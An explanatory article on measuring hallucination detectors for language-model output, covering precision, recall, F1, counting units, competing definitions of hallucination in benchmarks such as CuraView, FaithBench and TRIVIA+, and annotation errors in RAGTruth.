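# Precision, recall and F1 for hallucination detection when hallucinations are rare or their definition varies

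## How the errors of a hallucination detector are counted

A hallucination is a statement generated by a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that the source material contradicts or does not support. A hallucination detector is a second program that checks the generated text against the source and returns a judgement, usually one for each sentence. In a hospital, for example, a model may draft a discharge summary from a patient's record. If the summary lists a penicillin allergy and the record does not, the detector should flag that sentence.

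Many detectors are themselves prompted language models. In a typical prompt, from *Averaging Bias* (2026), the model gets a source document and one sentence from a summary of it, and must return 1 if the document supports every factual claim in the sentence and 0 if it doesn't or the model is unsure. *FaithLens* (2025) presents a model trained for the job, which takes a document and a single claim and returns a verdict with an explanation. Other detectors produce a number, such as an estimated probability that the sentence is hallucinated, and the user picks a threshold above which a sentence is flagged. Changing the threshold changes which sentences the detector flags, so its precision, recall and F1 apply only to the threshold at which they were measured.

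Scoring a detector also requires gold labels, which the evaluator accepts as true. They usually come from people who have checked the same text against the same source.

### The detector's errors and the model's errors

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's sentences, or of its answers, that are hallucinated. It is easy to confuse with the error rates of the detector that checks them, because both are percentages calculated from the same text.

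*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the share of answers a detector flags can differ from the share that are hallucinated. Three small language models each answered the same 300 general-knowledge questions, and a human annotator marked every answer as hallucinated or not. The hallucination rates were 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B, 44.7% for Llama-3-8B and 51.0% for Mistral-7B. Seven language models then judged the same answers against short reference answers. Under one prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 of Mistral-7B's hallucinated answers but also 144 of the 147 sound ones. In total it flagged 99% of the answers, nearly double the 51% that the annotator had marked as hallucinated. Under a different prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 of the same answers and missed 17 hallucinated ones.

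"Precision" can also be confusing because it means different things for detectors and generating models. For a detector, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), it is the share of a generating model's claims that are supported. A model can raise that share by saying very little. The frontier model with the highest precision on the paper's benchmark covered only 46% of the relevant facts.

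### Faithful to the source, or true

GPT-5.4 responded differently to the two prompts because one was about faithfulness and the other was about factuality. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines faithfulness as alignment with a specific input source. Factuality is consistency with what is known about the world.

Valjakka and colleagues define an answer as unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. They define it as factually wrong if it contains at least one claim that contradicts the reference, or at least one specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is false. Under both definitions, a correct bare answer passes, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail fails. The definitions differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. For example, if the question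 is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, where parliament has sat since 1927" is unfaithful but not factually wrong.

The human annotator had labelled answers for factual correctness, so a judge looking for unfaithfulness was bound to raise many false alarms on answers that contained extra material. To test this explanation, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers and ran the faithfulness prompt on them again. The share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the extra material accounted for more than half of the false alarms in the set, but not all of them.

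Faithfulness to a short reference answer is a poor stand-in for truth, but faithfulness to the source is the natural target for clinical notes, and for summaries generally. A discharge summary is supposed to report what the patient's record contains, so it should not include an undocumented diagnosis, even if the patient turns out to have the disease. Faithfulness is also all that an annotator can check without examining the patient. General-purpose benchmarks often have the same target. For example, *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) places HaluEval, a collection of question-answering, dialogue and summary examples, under faithfulness because its labels compare each text with a source.

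### One hundred sentences

Suppose a model drafts several discharge summaries totaling 100 sentences. A clinician checks each sentence against the patient's record and finds that 10 are hallucinated and 90 are sound. A detector flags 12 sentences, 6 of which are hallucinated. Hallucinated sentences are the positive class because the detector is meant to find them. Each sentence falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is hallucinated and whether the detector flagged it.

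| | Hallucinated (gold label) | Sound (gold label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 true positives (TP) | 6 false positives (FP) | 12 |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives (FN) | 84 true negatives (TN) | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

All the usual metrics are ratios of these cells.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged sentences that are hallucinated | TP / (TP + FP) | 6/12 = 0.50 |
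| Recall | share of hallucinated sentences that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | share of sound sentences that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 6/90 = 0.067 |
| Prevalence | share of all sentences that are hallucinated | (TP + FN) / all | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy | share of all sentences that the detector gets right | (TP + TN) / all | 90/100 = 0.90 |
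| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 12/22 = 0.55 |

In medicine, recall is called sensitivity and precision is called positive predictive value. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. The false positive rate and precision both depend on the 6 false alarms, but the false positive rate divides by the number of sound sentences and precision divides by the number of flagged sentences. This detector can therefore flag fewer than 7% of sound sentences and still be wrong about half the sentences it flags. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as hallucinations get rarer.

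F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). Substituting the cell counts and cancelling gives the formula in the table. Its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged sentences (TP + FP) plus the number of gold positives (TP + FN), which in the example is 12 + 10 = 22. A reader can therefore recompute a paper's F1 from the numbers of hits, flagged sentences and gold positives, without knowing how many sound sentences the test contained.

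The error counts and F1 depend on which class is treated as positive. If sound sentences are the positives, the same table gives 84 true positives, 4 false positives and 6 false negatives, and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.94. This can happen by accident with the prompt in *Averaging Bias*, which uses 1 for a faithful sentence, because much scoring software treats the label 1 as positive by default.

*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, explicitly defines hallucination as its positive class. Its main results are the share of hallucinated completions that a judge rejects, which is recall, and the share of correct completions that the judge accepts. Precision can be calculated from these two shares as recall divided by the sum of recall and the share of correct completions wrongly rejected, but only when there are equal numbers of hallucinated and correct completions,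 as in *Delulu*. With that even split, a judge that rejects 90% of the hallucinated completions and accepts 95% of the correct ones would have a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

### Why F1 and not accuracy

The detector in the example has an accuracy of 90%. A detector that never flags anything has the same accuracy, since it gets all 90 sound sentences right and only the 10 hallucinated ones wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a detector that finds six of the ten hallucinated sentences from one that finds none. This problem gets worse as hallucinations become rarer. If 900 more sound sentences are added and the working detector flags none of them, its accuracy rises to 99% although it has found no more hallucinations, while its precision, recall and F1 stay the same.

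The same problem arose earlier in search engines. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2009), in the chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval*, point out that more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to almost any query, so a system can achieve high accuracy by returning nothing. Precision and recall focus on the rare class instead. Hallucination detection fits a rule of thumb from a blog post, *F-measure versus accuracy* (2007), which suggests using these measures for tasks like finding the names in a text, where it would make no sense to ask someone for all the non-names.

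Ranking detectors requires combining precision and recall into one score, and an ordinary average does this poorly. A detector that flags all 100 sentences has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10, which average 0.55. The working detector, with a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.50, has the same average. F1 uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two values, so the detector that flags everything scores 0.18 and the working detector scores 0.55. The detector that flags nothing scores 0. Manning and colleagues defend the harmonic mean with a more extreme case, a search in which one document in 10,000 is relevant. Returning the whole collection gives an ordinary average of about 50% but an F1 of 0.02%.

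F1 goes back to the chapter *Evaluation* in van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979). Van Rijsbergen measured the mismatch between the set of relevant documents and the set of retrieved documents by counting the documents that belong to only one set and dividing by the sum of the two sets' sizes. F1 is one minus this measure, E. The example has 6 false positives and 4 false negatives, so E is 10/22, or 0.45. Van Rijsbergen also gave a general version with a parameter β, for a user who attaches β times as much importance to recall as to precision. The 1 in F1 means that β equals 1.

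F1 entered language processing through the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4), a 1992 contest in which programs read reports of terrorist incidents and filled in forms about them. The organisers had trouble ranking the entrants because recall and precision mattered equally, and improving one tended to lower the other. In *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, Chinchor adopted van Rijsbergen's measure as the single score and approved of the way it favours balanced systems. A system with 50% recall and 50% precision scores 0.50, while one with 20% recall and 80% precision scores 0.32. The name "F" seems to have been an accident. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) reports a recollection that the MUC-4 organisers took the letter from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

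Hallucination research has mostly inherited its use of F1. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, choose it partly because earlier work did and partly because the score is not dominated by sound text, which makes up the majority. The second reason is a good one when hallucinations are rare. F1 has this property because its formula leaves out true negatives, which is also one of its critics' main complaints.

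### Counting something other than sentences

The formulas also apply when the 100 items are not sentences. An evaluator can score tokens (words or pieces of words), spans (stretches of text of any length), single claims, or whole answers, and this choice changes the score considerably.

In one example, the sentence "She went home on warfarin 5 mg daily" is wrong because the record gives the dose as 3 mg. The clinician marks "5 mg" as hallucinated, and the detector marks "warfarin 5 mg daily". If errors are counted by sentence, this is a true positive. *SOPO* (2026), which trains a detector to mark spans, counts overlapping characters instead, so only 4 of the 19 marked characters are correct. Precision is then 0.21, recall is 1.00 and F1 is 0.35, even though the flag would have led any reader straight to the mistake.

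The same thing happens on real data. Huang and Lane pooled 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people had marked hallucinated spans, and scored detectors on both spans and sentences. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span touched it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, when prompted to detect hallucinations, scored an average F1 of 0.498 on spans and 0.691 on sentences. A detector fine-tuned on one of the six datasets, RAGTruth, scored 0.518 and 0.638, so the two detectors' ranking reversed even though the texts and human annotations were the same. Boundaries explain part of the gap. GPT-5-mini's marks touched 74.9% of the gold spans, but those that ran too long did so by 23 words on average, and sentence scoring does not penalize most of that excess.

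Counting errors by sentence instead of by span can overrate a detector. On one set of short summaries, 91% of which contained a hallucination, a detector called PsiloQA scored 0.547 on spans and 0.906 on sentences. PsiloQA tends to flag almost everything, which lowers its score very little when almost everything is hallucinated.

The sentence is the usual unit for counting errors, mostly for practical reasons. Huang and Lane note that most annotated datasets label only sentences or whole answers, so there is often no finer gold label to score against. Labeling whole sentences also means that annotators don't have to agree on where an error begins. A whole-answer label is too blunt for a discharge summary, since it treats one bad sentence in forty the same as twenty and leaves the clinician to find them. Claims are a serious alternative because a sentence can contain more than one. "Admitted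 with pneumonia and treated with amoxicillin" contains two, and one may be right while the other is wrong. But a person or program has to split the text into claims first, and a different split gives a different number of items to divide by. Sentence boundaries are much easier to fix in advance, and a sentence is short enough for a clinician to check against the record and delete. The drawback is that a sentence with one wrong dose and a sentence wrong in every detail each count as one error.

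## Deciding which sentences count as hallucinated

Evaluators who count errors by sentence still have to agree on which sentences are errors. Suppose a patient's record shows an admission for pneumonia and a course of azithromycin 500 mg, and doesn't mention any surgery. A summary that gives the azithromycin dose as 250 mg contradicts the record. A summary that mentions an appendectomy doesn't contradict the record, since the operation could have happened elsewhere, but nothing in the record supports it. Only the wrong dose is a hallucination under a narrow definition that requires a contradiction, while a broad definition that includes unsupported claims covers both.

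Other sentences are harder to classify. "She has diabetes" is a reasonable inference from the metformin, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. "Azithromycin is a macrolide antibiotic" is true and harmless but isn't in the record. An evaluator needs rules for such cases before scoring starts, because each rule changes which sentences are counted as hallucinated in the error table.

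### Three labelling schemes

*CuraView* (Ye, He et al., 2026) grades every sentence of a discharge summary by the evidence for it in the patient's record. E1 means explicit support, and E2 means indirect support, such as a diagnosis of diabetes that rests only on a metformin prescription. E3 means no support, and E4 means contradiction. Sentences graded E3 or E4 count as hallucinated. The check for contradiction comes first, so a sentence that conflicts with the record gets E4 even if most of it is correct.

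It is unclear which sentences belong in E3. Ye and colleagues describe it as covering only statements that lack evidence and also look problematic in context. Their formula omits the second condition and assigns E3 to any sentence that doesn't conflict with the record and whose support falls below a threshold. The software also treats it as an inconsistency if a detector labels a sentence sound without grading it E1 or E2. A harmless sentence with no support in the record, like the one about macrolide antibiotics, therefore doesn't fit naturally into any of the grades.

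*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about a supplied article. Annotators labelled each sentence Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Supplementary sentences are remarks that don't bear on the question, such as a note that the answer reflects the model's understanding of the article. Supported and Supplementary sentences count as faithful, and the other two kinds as unfaithful.

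The TRIVIA+ guidelines let annotators accept a paraphrase, a calculation or a conclusion that follows from the article. For example, if the article says a company will pick, pack and ship products, the statement that the company handles fulfillment logistics is Supported. Annotators may look up general terms and concepts, but not specific people, dates or events. In one example, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article gives only his surname. The correct label is Not Mentioned, even though the job title is right. A sentence that repeats a well-known error from the article is still Supported.

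*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also considers whether a reader would mind the error. Annotators marked spans in 750 summaries by ten language models. An Unwanted hallucination either contradicts the passage (intrinsic) or adds something that the passage doesn't support and that isn't factual (extrinsic). A Benign one is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it. In Questionable cases, people could reasonably disagree about whether there is a hallucination. When Bao and colleagues score detectors, they count Unwanted and Questionable as hallucinated and Benign as sound.

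The table applies the written rules of each scheme to the four example sentences. It assumes that the patient never had an appendectomy.

| Sentence in the summary | CuraView | TRIVIA+ | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She took azithromycin 250 mg." | E4: hallucinated | Contradicted: hallucinated | Unwanted, intrinsic: hallucinated |
| "She has had an appendectomy." | E3: hallucinated | Not Mentioned: hallucinated | Unwanted, extrinsic: hallucinated |
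| "She has diabetes." | E2: sound | Supported or Not Mentioned, depending on whether the annotator accepts the inference | Benign or Questionable: could go either way |
| "Azithromycin is a macrolide antibiotic." | E3 by the formula: hallucinated | Supported, as a general term: sound | Benign: sound |

All three schemes agree on the wrong dose and the invented operation but differ on the other two sentences. Even when two schemes have similar-looking labels, the labels don't match exactly. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared the categories of the main hallucination benchmarks. RAGTruth separates conflict with the source from "baseless" information, and splits each into evident and subtle cases. ANAH has categories for contradictions, unverifiable statements and sentences that contain no checkable fact. Belikova and Rykov conclude that such categories correspond many-to-many,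 and that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if their definitions, units, metrics and data are compatible enough.

### Counting harmless errors

FaithBench shows how much it can matter whether harmless errors count as hallucinations. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label of any span in it, then calculated hallucination rates for ten models under three definitions. When only Unwanted errors counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 48.0% and tied for third best. Adding Questionable errors raised its rate to 61.3% and put it fourth, and adding Benign errors raised it to 82.7% and put it seventh. From the narrowest definition to the broadest, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose from 44.0% to 61.3%, and it moved from second to first. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues selected summaries on which existing detectors disagreed.

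The borderline labels are also the ones that people apply least consistently. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for separating consistent from Unwanted summaries and fell to 0.679 with Benign as a third class. It was 0.582 when they merged Benign with consistent and made Questionable the third class. Some of the disagreement over a broad definition is therefore between careful readers, and no detector can resolve it.

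For nine of the 13 detectors tested on FaithBench, more than 70% of the mistakes were Unwanted hallucinations that the detector marked as consistent. Borderline cases are therefore not the main reason that detectors do badly on the benchmark, and a more lenient rule for them would not have corrected these mistakes.

Letting annotators use common sense to decide which hallucinations are "harmless" is risky for discharge summaries. Readers expect a phrase like "She tolerated the procedure well" and hardly notice it, but if the record contains nothing about how the procedure went, the next doctor may rely on an invented claim. Some clinical evaluations instead grade errors as major or minor, which keeps the harmless ones in the count.

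### CuraView's test on 50 patients

CuraView is a good test of how the definition of hallucination affects detectors' scores. Ye and colleagues scored the same detectors on the same sentences twice, once counting only contradictions as hallucinations (E4) and once also counting unsupported statements (E3+E4).

The data come from the "brief hospital course", a section of the discharge summary, for 250 emergency patients at one American hospital. A language model picked out sentences with checkable facts and rewrote some of them to contain an error, at a default rate of 40%. The errors had to be plausible, so "pneumonia" could become "tuberculosis" and aspirin 81 mg could become 325 mg, but a blood pressure of 500/300 was not allowed. Six of the seven error types, such as wrong diagnoses, doses and test results, conflict with the record and have the gold label E4. The seventh, invented facts,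 has the gold label E3. Sentences without a planted error count as sound.

The detector uses a separate knowledge graph for each patient, which links the patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and other entries. For each sentence, it retrieves the 20 most relevant items in the graph and their immediate neighbours. A language model then compares the sentence with this evidence and returns a verdict, an error type, a grade and its reasoning.

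Ye and colleagues tried four models in this role. One was Qwen3-Plus, a large commercial model from Alibaba. The other three were versions of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model. They used one as released (the base model) and fine-tuned the other two. They trained the "original" version on 4,600 examples from 200 of the patients, and the "curated" version on a subset with faulty examples removed. The test set was 1,103 sentences from the other 50 patients.

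| Detector | F1 (E4) | Recall (E4) | Precision (E4) | F1 (E3+E4) | Recall (E3+E4) | Precision (E3+E4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus | 0.791 | 0.745 | 0.842 | 0.658 | 0.833 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.554 | 0.430 | 0.779 | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3-14B, original fine-tuning | 0.803 | 0.748 | 0.867 | 0.753 | 0.841 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-14B, curated fine-tuning | 0.831 | 0.909 | 0.765 | 0.823 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

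The curated model ranks first under both definitions, but the base model moves from last place under the narrow definition, which counts only contradictions, to second under the broad one, which also counts unsupported statements. Qwen3-Plus scores 0.791 against the base model's 0.554 under the narrow definition, and 0.658 against 0.777 under the broad one. The original fine-tuning raises the base model's score by 0.249 under the narrow definition but slightly lowers it under the broad one.

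### Why the base model overtakes Qwen3-Plus

The test set probably had too few invented facts to explain the results, even if the base model is good at finding them and Qwen3-Plus is bad at it. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the test errors were invented facts (E3), but only 188 of the 4,042 training errors were, or about 5%. If the test set was similar, the broad definition adds only 5 gold positives to every 95.

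The definition also changes which flags count, and this has a much larger effect. The E3+E4 score counts every flag, whatever its grade, while the E4 score apparently counts a flag only if the detector graded the sentence E4. Ye and colleagues don't state this, but it is hard to explain otherwise why the base model's recall rises from 43.0% to 74.9% when E3 is included. If the same flags counted in both scores, a rise that large would require at least 56% of the test errors to be invented facts, even if the model found every one of them.

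Recall and precision give approximate counts. If 95 of 100 planted errors are E4 and 5 are E3, Qwen3-Plus, with a recall of 0.745 on E4, correctly flags about 71 sentences (0.745 × 95). Its precision is 0.842, so it flags about 84 sentences (71 / 0.842), about 13 of them falsely. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Per 100 planted errors | Qwen3-Plus | Qwen3-14B, base |
|---|---|---|
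| Correct flags, E4 only | 71 | 41 |
| False flags, E4 only | 13 | 12 |
| Correct flags, E3+E4 | 83 | 75 |
| False flags, E3+E4 | 70 | 18 |

Counting Qwen3-Plus's E3 flags adds about 12 correct flags and 57 false ones, so its precision falls sharply. Counting the base model's E3 flags adds 34 correct flags and only 6 false ones. There are only 5 invented facts to find, so at least 29 of those 34 must be contradicted sentences that the base model flagged but graded as merely unsupported. The narrow score counts each of these as a miss.

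This reconstruction is an inference, and the 5% share can't be exactly right. With so few E3 errors, the curated model would have raised about 113 flags graded E4 per 100 planted errors, but only 103 flags of any grade. Its scores fit only if E3 makes up at least 13% of the test errors. At 15%, the pattern is the same. E3 flags add about 20 correct flags and 58 false ones for Qwen3-Plus, and 38 correct and 7 false for the base model. At least 23 of the base model's 38 would still be contradictions with the wrong grade.

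The base model's reported recall of 43.0% on contradictions is therefore misleading for anyone who plans to show clinicians every flag, because on either assumption the model flagged at least 70% of the contradicted sentences under one grade or the other. Ye and colleagues also report that fine-tuning improved F1 by 50%, from 0.554 for the base model to 0.831 for the curated one. Under the broad definition, the improvement is 6%, from 0.777 to 0.823. Much of the larger improvement probably comes from the model learning to assign the right grade to errors it already flagged.

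The false E3 flags have several possible causes. The detector checks only the evidence it retrieves, so it can't distinguish an entry it missed from one that doesn't exist. Records also imply some facts without stating them. Ye and colleagues describe a summary that correctly mentioned an intravenous infusion for dehydration, which CuraView graded E3 because the procedure records didn't list the infusion, although the discharge instructions implied it. Some of the "false" flags may also be correct, since a sentence with no planted error counts as sound even if the record doesn't support it.

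### Detectors that only answer yes or no

CuraView's ranking changes because its detectors assign a grade to each flag. Most detectors don't, so for them changing the definition affects only the gold labels. TRIVIA+ gives an idea of the size of this effect. Chen and colleagues report how often six detectors caught answers whose worst sentence was either Contradicted or Not Mentioned. All six caught the Contradicted answers more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, caught 83.2% of the Contradicted answers and 74.1% of the Not Mentioned ones.

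These percentages, together with the detectors' overall recall, imply that the test set had about 197 contradicted answers and 27 that were merely unsupported. Recalculating F1 from these counts, with only the contradicted answers as positives, lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.694 to about 0.65, because its 20 correct flags on unsupported answers become false positives. The other five detectors also lose between 0.03 and 0.05. Claude still ranks first, and only detectors with almost equal scores change places.

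A narrower definition lowered every detector's score on TRIVIA+, but on CuraView it raised three detectors' scores and lowered the fourth's. The direction of the change depends on whether a detector can drop its E3 flags when the definition no longer includes them.

### The advertised lead over a baseline

Definitions of hallucination can also differ between rows of the same table. Ye and colleagues compare CuraView with two simpler detectors that use no knowledge graph. One, in the style of RAGTruth, finds relevant passages by ordinary text search and uses Qwen3-Plus to judge whether they support or contradict the sentence. Its F1 is 0.639, with a recall of 0.839 and a precision of 0.516. The other, with an F1 of 0.631, turns each sentence into questions, answers them from the record and compares the answers.

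The reported lead of 0.192 over the RAGTruth-style baseline comes from comparing the curated model's score on contradictions alone (0.831) with the baseline's score on every kind of inconsistency (0.639). Ye and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and call it an inherent limitation of comparing systems with different granularities. It is avoidable here, because they also report the curated model's score on E3+E4, which is 0.823. Using that score reduces the lead to 0.184.

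The lead hardly shrinks because the curated model happens to score about the same under both definitions. But the two detectors also use different language models. Ye and colleagues write that the baselines isolate the contribution of the knowledge graph, but the baselines run on Qwen3-Plus and the winning detector runs on a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B. When both sides use Qwen3-Plus, the size of the lead depends heavily on the definition. CuraView appears to lead by 0.152 when its E4 score of 0.791 is compared with the baseline's 0.639. On the broad definition it leads by only 0.019 (0.658 to 0.639), and its recall and precision are also nearly the same as the baseline's. Most of the remaining lead of 0.184 therefore seems to come from the fine-tuned model rather than the graph.

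### No standard definition

Different papers can define "hallucination" differently. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination in generated text, published between 2019 and 2024. The definitions differed in what the text has to agree with (the input, outside knowledge or itself), whether an error must contradict that source or may just be unverifiable, and how many types of error they distinguish.

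Most evaluations compared the text with its input, and only seven compared it with outside knowledge. For 11, it was unclear what the annotators had checked the text against. Five gave no definition. The definitions were generally vague about whether a statement had to be contradicted or just unverifiable to count as hallucinated. One medical study's definition covered missing as well as incorrect information, but only if it could lead to treatment errors after discharge. Another study told annotators to look for "stuff that is not factual". Only six evaluations gave annotators examples, which are the easiest way to settle cases like the metformin inference.

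*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that the field has too many definitions, each capturing a different facet, and that nobody should claim a hallucination without first specifying the reference that counts as true. That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't fully determine which sentences count as hallucinated. Ye and colleagues specify the patient's record as their reference, and their ranking still changes with the treatment of statements that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

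An unstated definition also affects detectors that are prompted language models, because different models then apply different definitions. Valjakka and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 28 of Mistral-7B's 147 sound answers under the same faithfulness prompt that had led GPT-5.4 to flag nearly all of them. When the prompt distinguished missing information from contradicted information, Claude wrongly flagged 24, so the new prompt changed its results far less than GPT-5.4's. In a separate test on GPT-5-mini, they varied the definition and the amount of structure in the prompt independently. Changing the definition improved agreement with the human labels, but adding structure made no detectable difference.

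### Narrow or broad

The best argument for a narrow definition is that a contradiction is easy to verify. A clinician can compare the wrong dose with the right one in seconds. To confirm that a statement has no support, the clinician has to search the whole record, which may be hundreds of pages long and is never complete. The infusion for dehydration shows how easily a sound sentence can be judged unsupported. Ye and colleagues make E4 their primary measure for a different reason, which is that errors the record directly contradicts pose the most immediate risk. They also warn that false alarms wear down doctors' trust, and suggest showing E4 flags at once and queuing E3 flags. In such a system, the E4 score is the right one for the flags shown at once.

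But an invented statement can be just as dangerous as an altered one. A penicillin allergy that appears nowhere in the record may contradict nothing in it, yet it can still lead a doctor to avoid the best drug. A narrow definition leaves such errors out of the score. They may be common, since invented facts made up most of what CuraView flagged in summaries that another model wrote without planted errors. A statement without support in the record is also unfaithful even if it is true.

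For discharge summaries, the broad definition is the better basis for the main score. It should allow fair inferences and come with written examples of what counts as fair. Unsupported statements are harder to label, but they should still be included and labelled carefully. The evaluator should also report recall on contradictions separately, as the share of sentences with the gold label "contradicted" that the detector flagged for any reason. The detector doesn't need to grade the sentences it flags for this.

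Precision can't be split in the same way. A false positive is a sound sentence, neither contradicted nor unsupported, so only the detector's own grade could place it in either group. A separate precision or F1 for contradictions therefore always depends on how the detector grades the sentences it flags. A paper that reports either score should explain how it counts a contradicted sentence that the detector flags but grades wrongly.

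Gold labels should record the kind of error even if the main score ignores it, because evaluators can't recover it later from yes-or-no labels. If they label sentences as contradicted, unsupported, inferred or supported, they can compute the score under either definition and match the one a competing paper used.

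## Checking the labels the detector is scored against

Annotators who share a written definition still overlook some hallucinated sentences and mark some sound ones as hallucinated. These mistakes count against a detector that judges the sentences correctly. Flagging an overlooked hallucination counts as a false positive, and not flagging a wrongly marked sentence counts as a miss.

### RAGTruth and its re-annotations

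The annotators of RAGTruth, a widely used benchmark, worked carefully but still missed many hallucinations. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 answers that six language models wrote from supplied material, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarized news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked the hallucinated spans in each answer, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The annotators found at least one hallucination in 43.1% of the answers.

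The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Their agreement on answers is high even after accounting for chance. If each had marked a random 43.1% of answers, they would have agreed 51% of the time, so Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) is about 0.83. But annotators can also agree because they both overlooked the same error.

For RAGTruth++, which Blue Guardrails published in 2025, two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the question-answering and summarization responses in the test set. The number of spans marked as hallucinations rose from 86 to 865, or from about one per five responses to about two per response.

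Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then re-annotated the test set of 2,675 answers across all three tasks and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model judged each answer and flagged the 1,546 where its judgement differed from the original annotation. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each flagged answer and settled disagreements by discussion. They left the other labels unchanged after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% of those correct, which means at most one mistake.

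RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original RAGTruth and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. The new annotators marked at least one span in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. If they cleared few of the answers that the original annotators had marked, the number of hallucinated answers rose from about 990 to about 1,670, and prevalence rose from 37% to 62%.

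Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 new spans by type.

| Type of missed error | New spans | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 | 39% | The source describes Turkey only as the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The summary calls it a common route for joining a terrorist group. |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25% | An illness affected 100 people, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew. The summary has "100 passengers and 5 crew". |
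| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 18% | A fraternity would need to establish financial damages in order to sue. The summary states that it can't. |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8% | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe". |
| Other | 366 | 10% | |

### Did the new annotators widen the definition?

The written definitions used by Yu and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues both count any claim that the supplied text doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. The original annotators marked details such as the name of a local officer who didn't appear in the source, and added a tag to those that might be true. One of the original categories, "subtle" baseless information, already covered inferred details and subjective assumptions.

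The new annotators may still have applied the same definition more strictly. The 900 numeric and logical errors are errors under any definition, so the original annotators must have overlooked them. Generalizations and inferences, which make up 56% of the new spans, are less clear-cut. Some readers would accept the sentence about Turkey as a fair paraphrase, just as some would accept "She has diabetes" based on a metformin prescription.

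The review process could also have pushed the labels towards strictness. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of answers that the language model flagged and as the number whose final labels differ from the originals. This may be loose wording. If both figures are correct, the reviewers never upheld the original annotation of a flagged answer, which would suggest that the model's objections influenced them. Yu and colleagues also use the new labels to test their own detector, which gets the highest F1 and is also built on a language model. The new labels probably contain many real corrections, but a comparison of detectors would be more convincing on labels that didn't start from one model's objections.

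### The same detector on old and new labels

Yu and colleagues report scores only on the new labels, but one detector they tested, *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025), already had published scores on the old labels. It is a small model trained on RAGTruth's training set to mark unsupported text.

| LettuceDetect scored on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, original labels | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.792 |
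| Answers, RAGTruth-Enhance | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| Spans, original labels | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.589 |
| Spans, RAGTruth-Enhance | 0.727 | 0.294 | 0.419 |

Yu and colleagues don't specify which of the two LettuceDetect models they ran, so the comparison is slightly uncertain. The original scores in the table are for the larger model. The smaller one scored 0.761 on answers and 0.554 on spans, so the choice of model can't explain the drop.

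These scores and the estimated numbers of hallucinated answers give approximate counts. The detector flagged about 960 answers in the first test and 1,000 in the second, so its behaviour hardly changed. Its false alarms fell from about 190 to 90, so roughly half of the original false alarms were in fact correct detections. But its misses rose from about 220 to 760. Kovács and Recski trained the detector on the original labels, and annotators who overlooked subtle errors in the test set had presumably overlooked them in the training set too.

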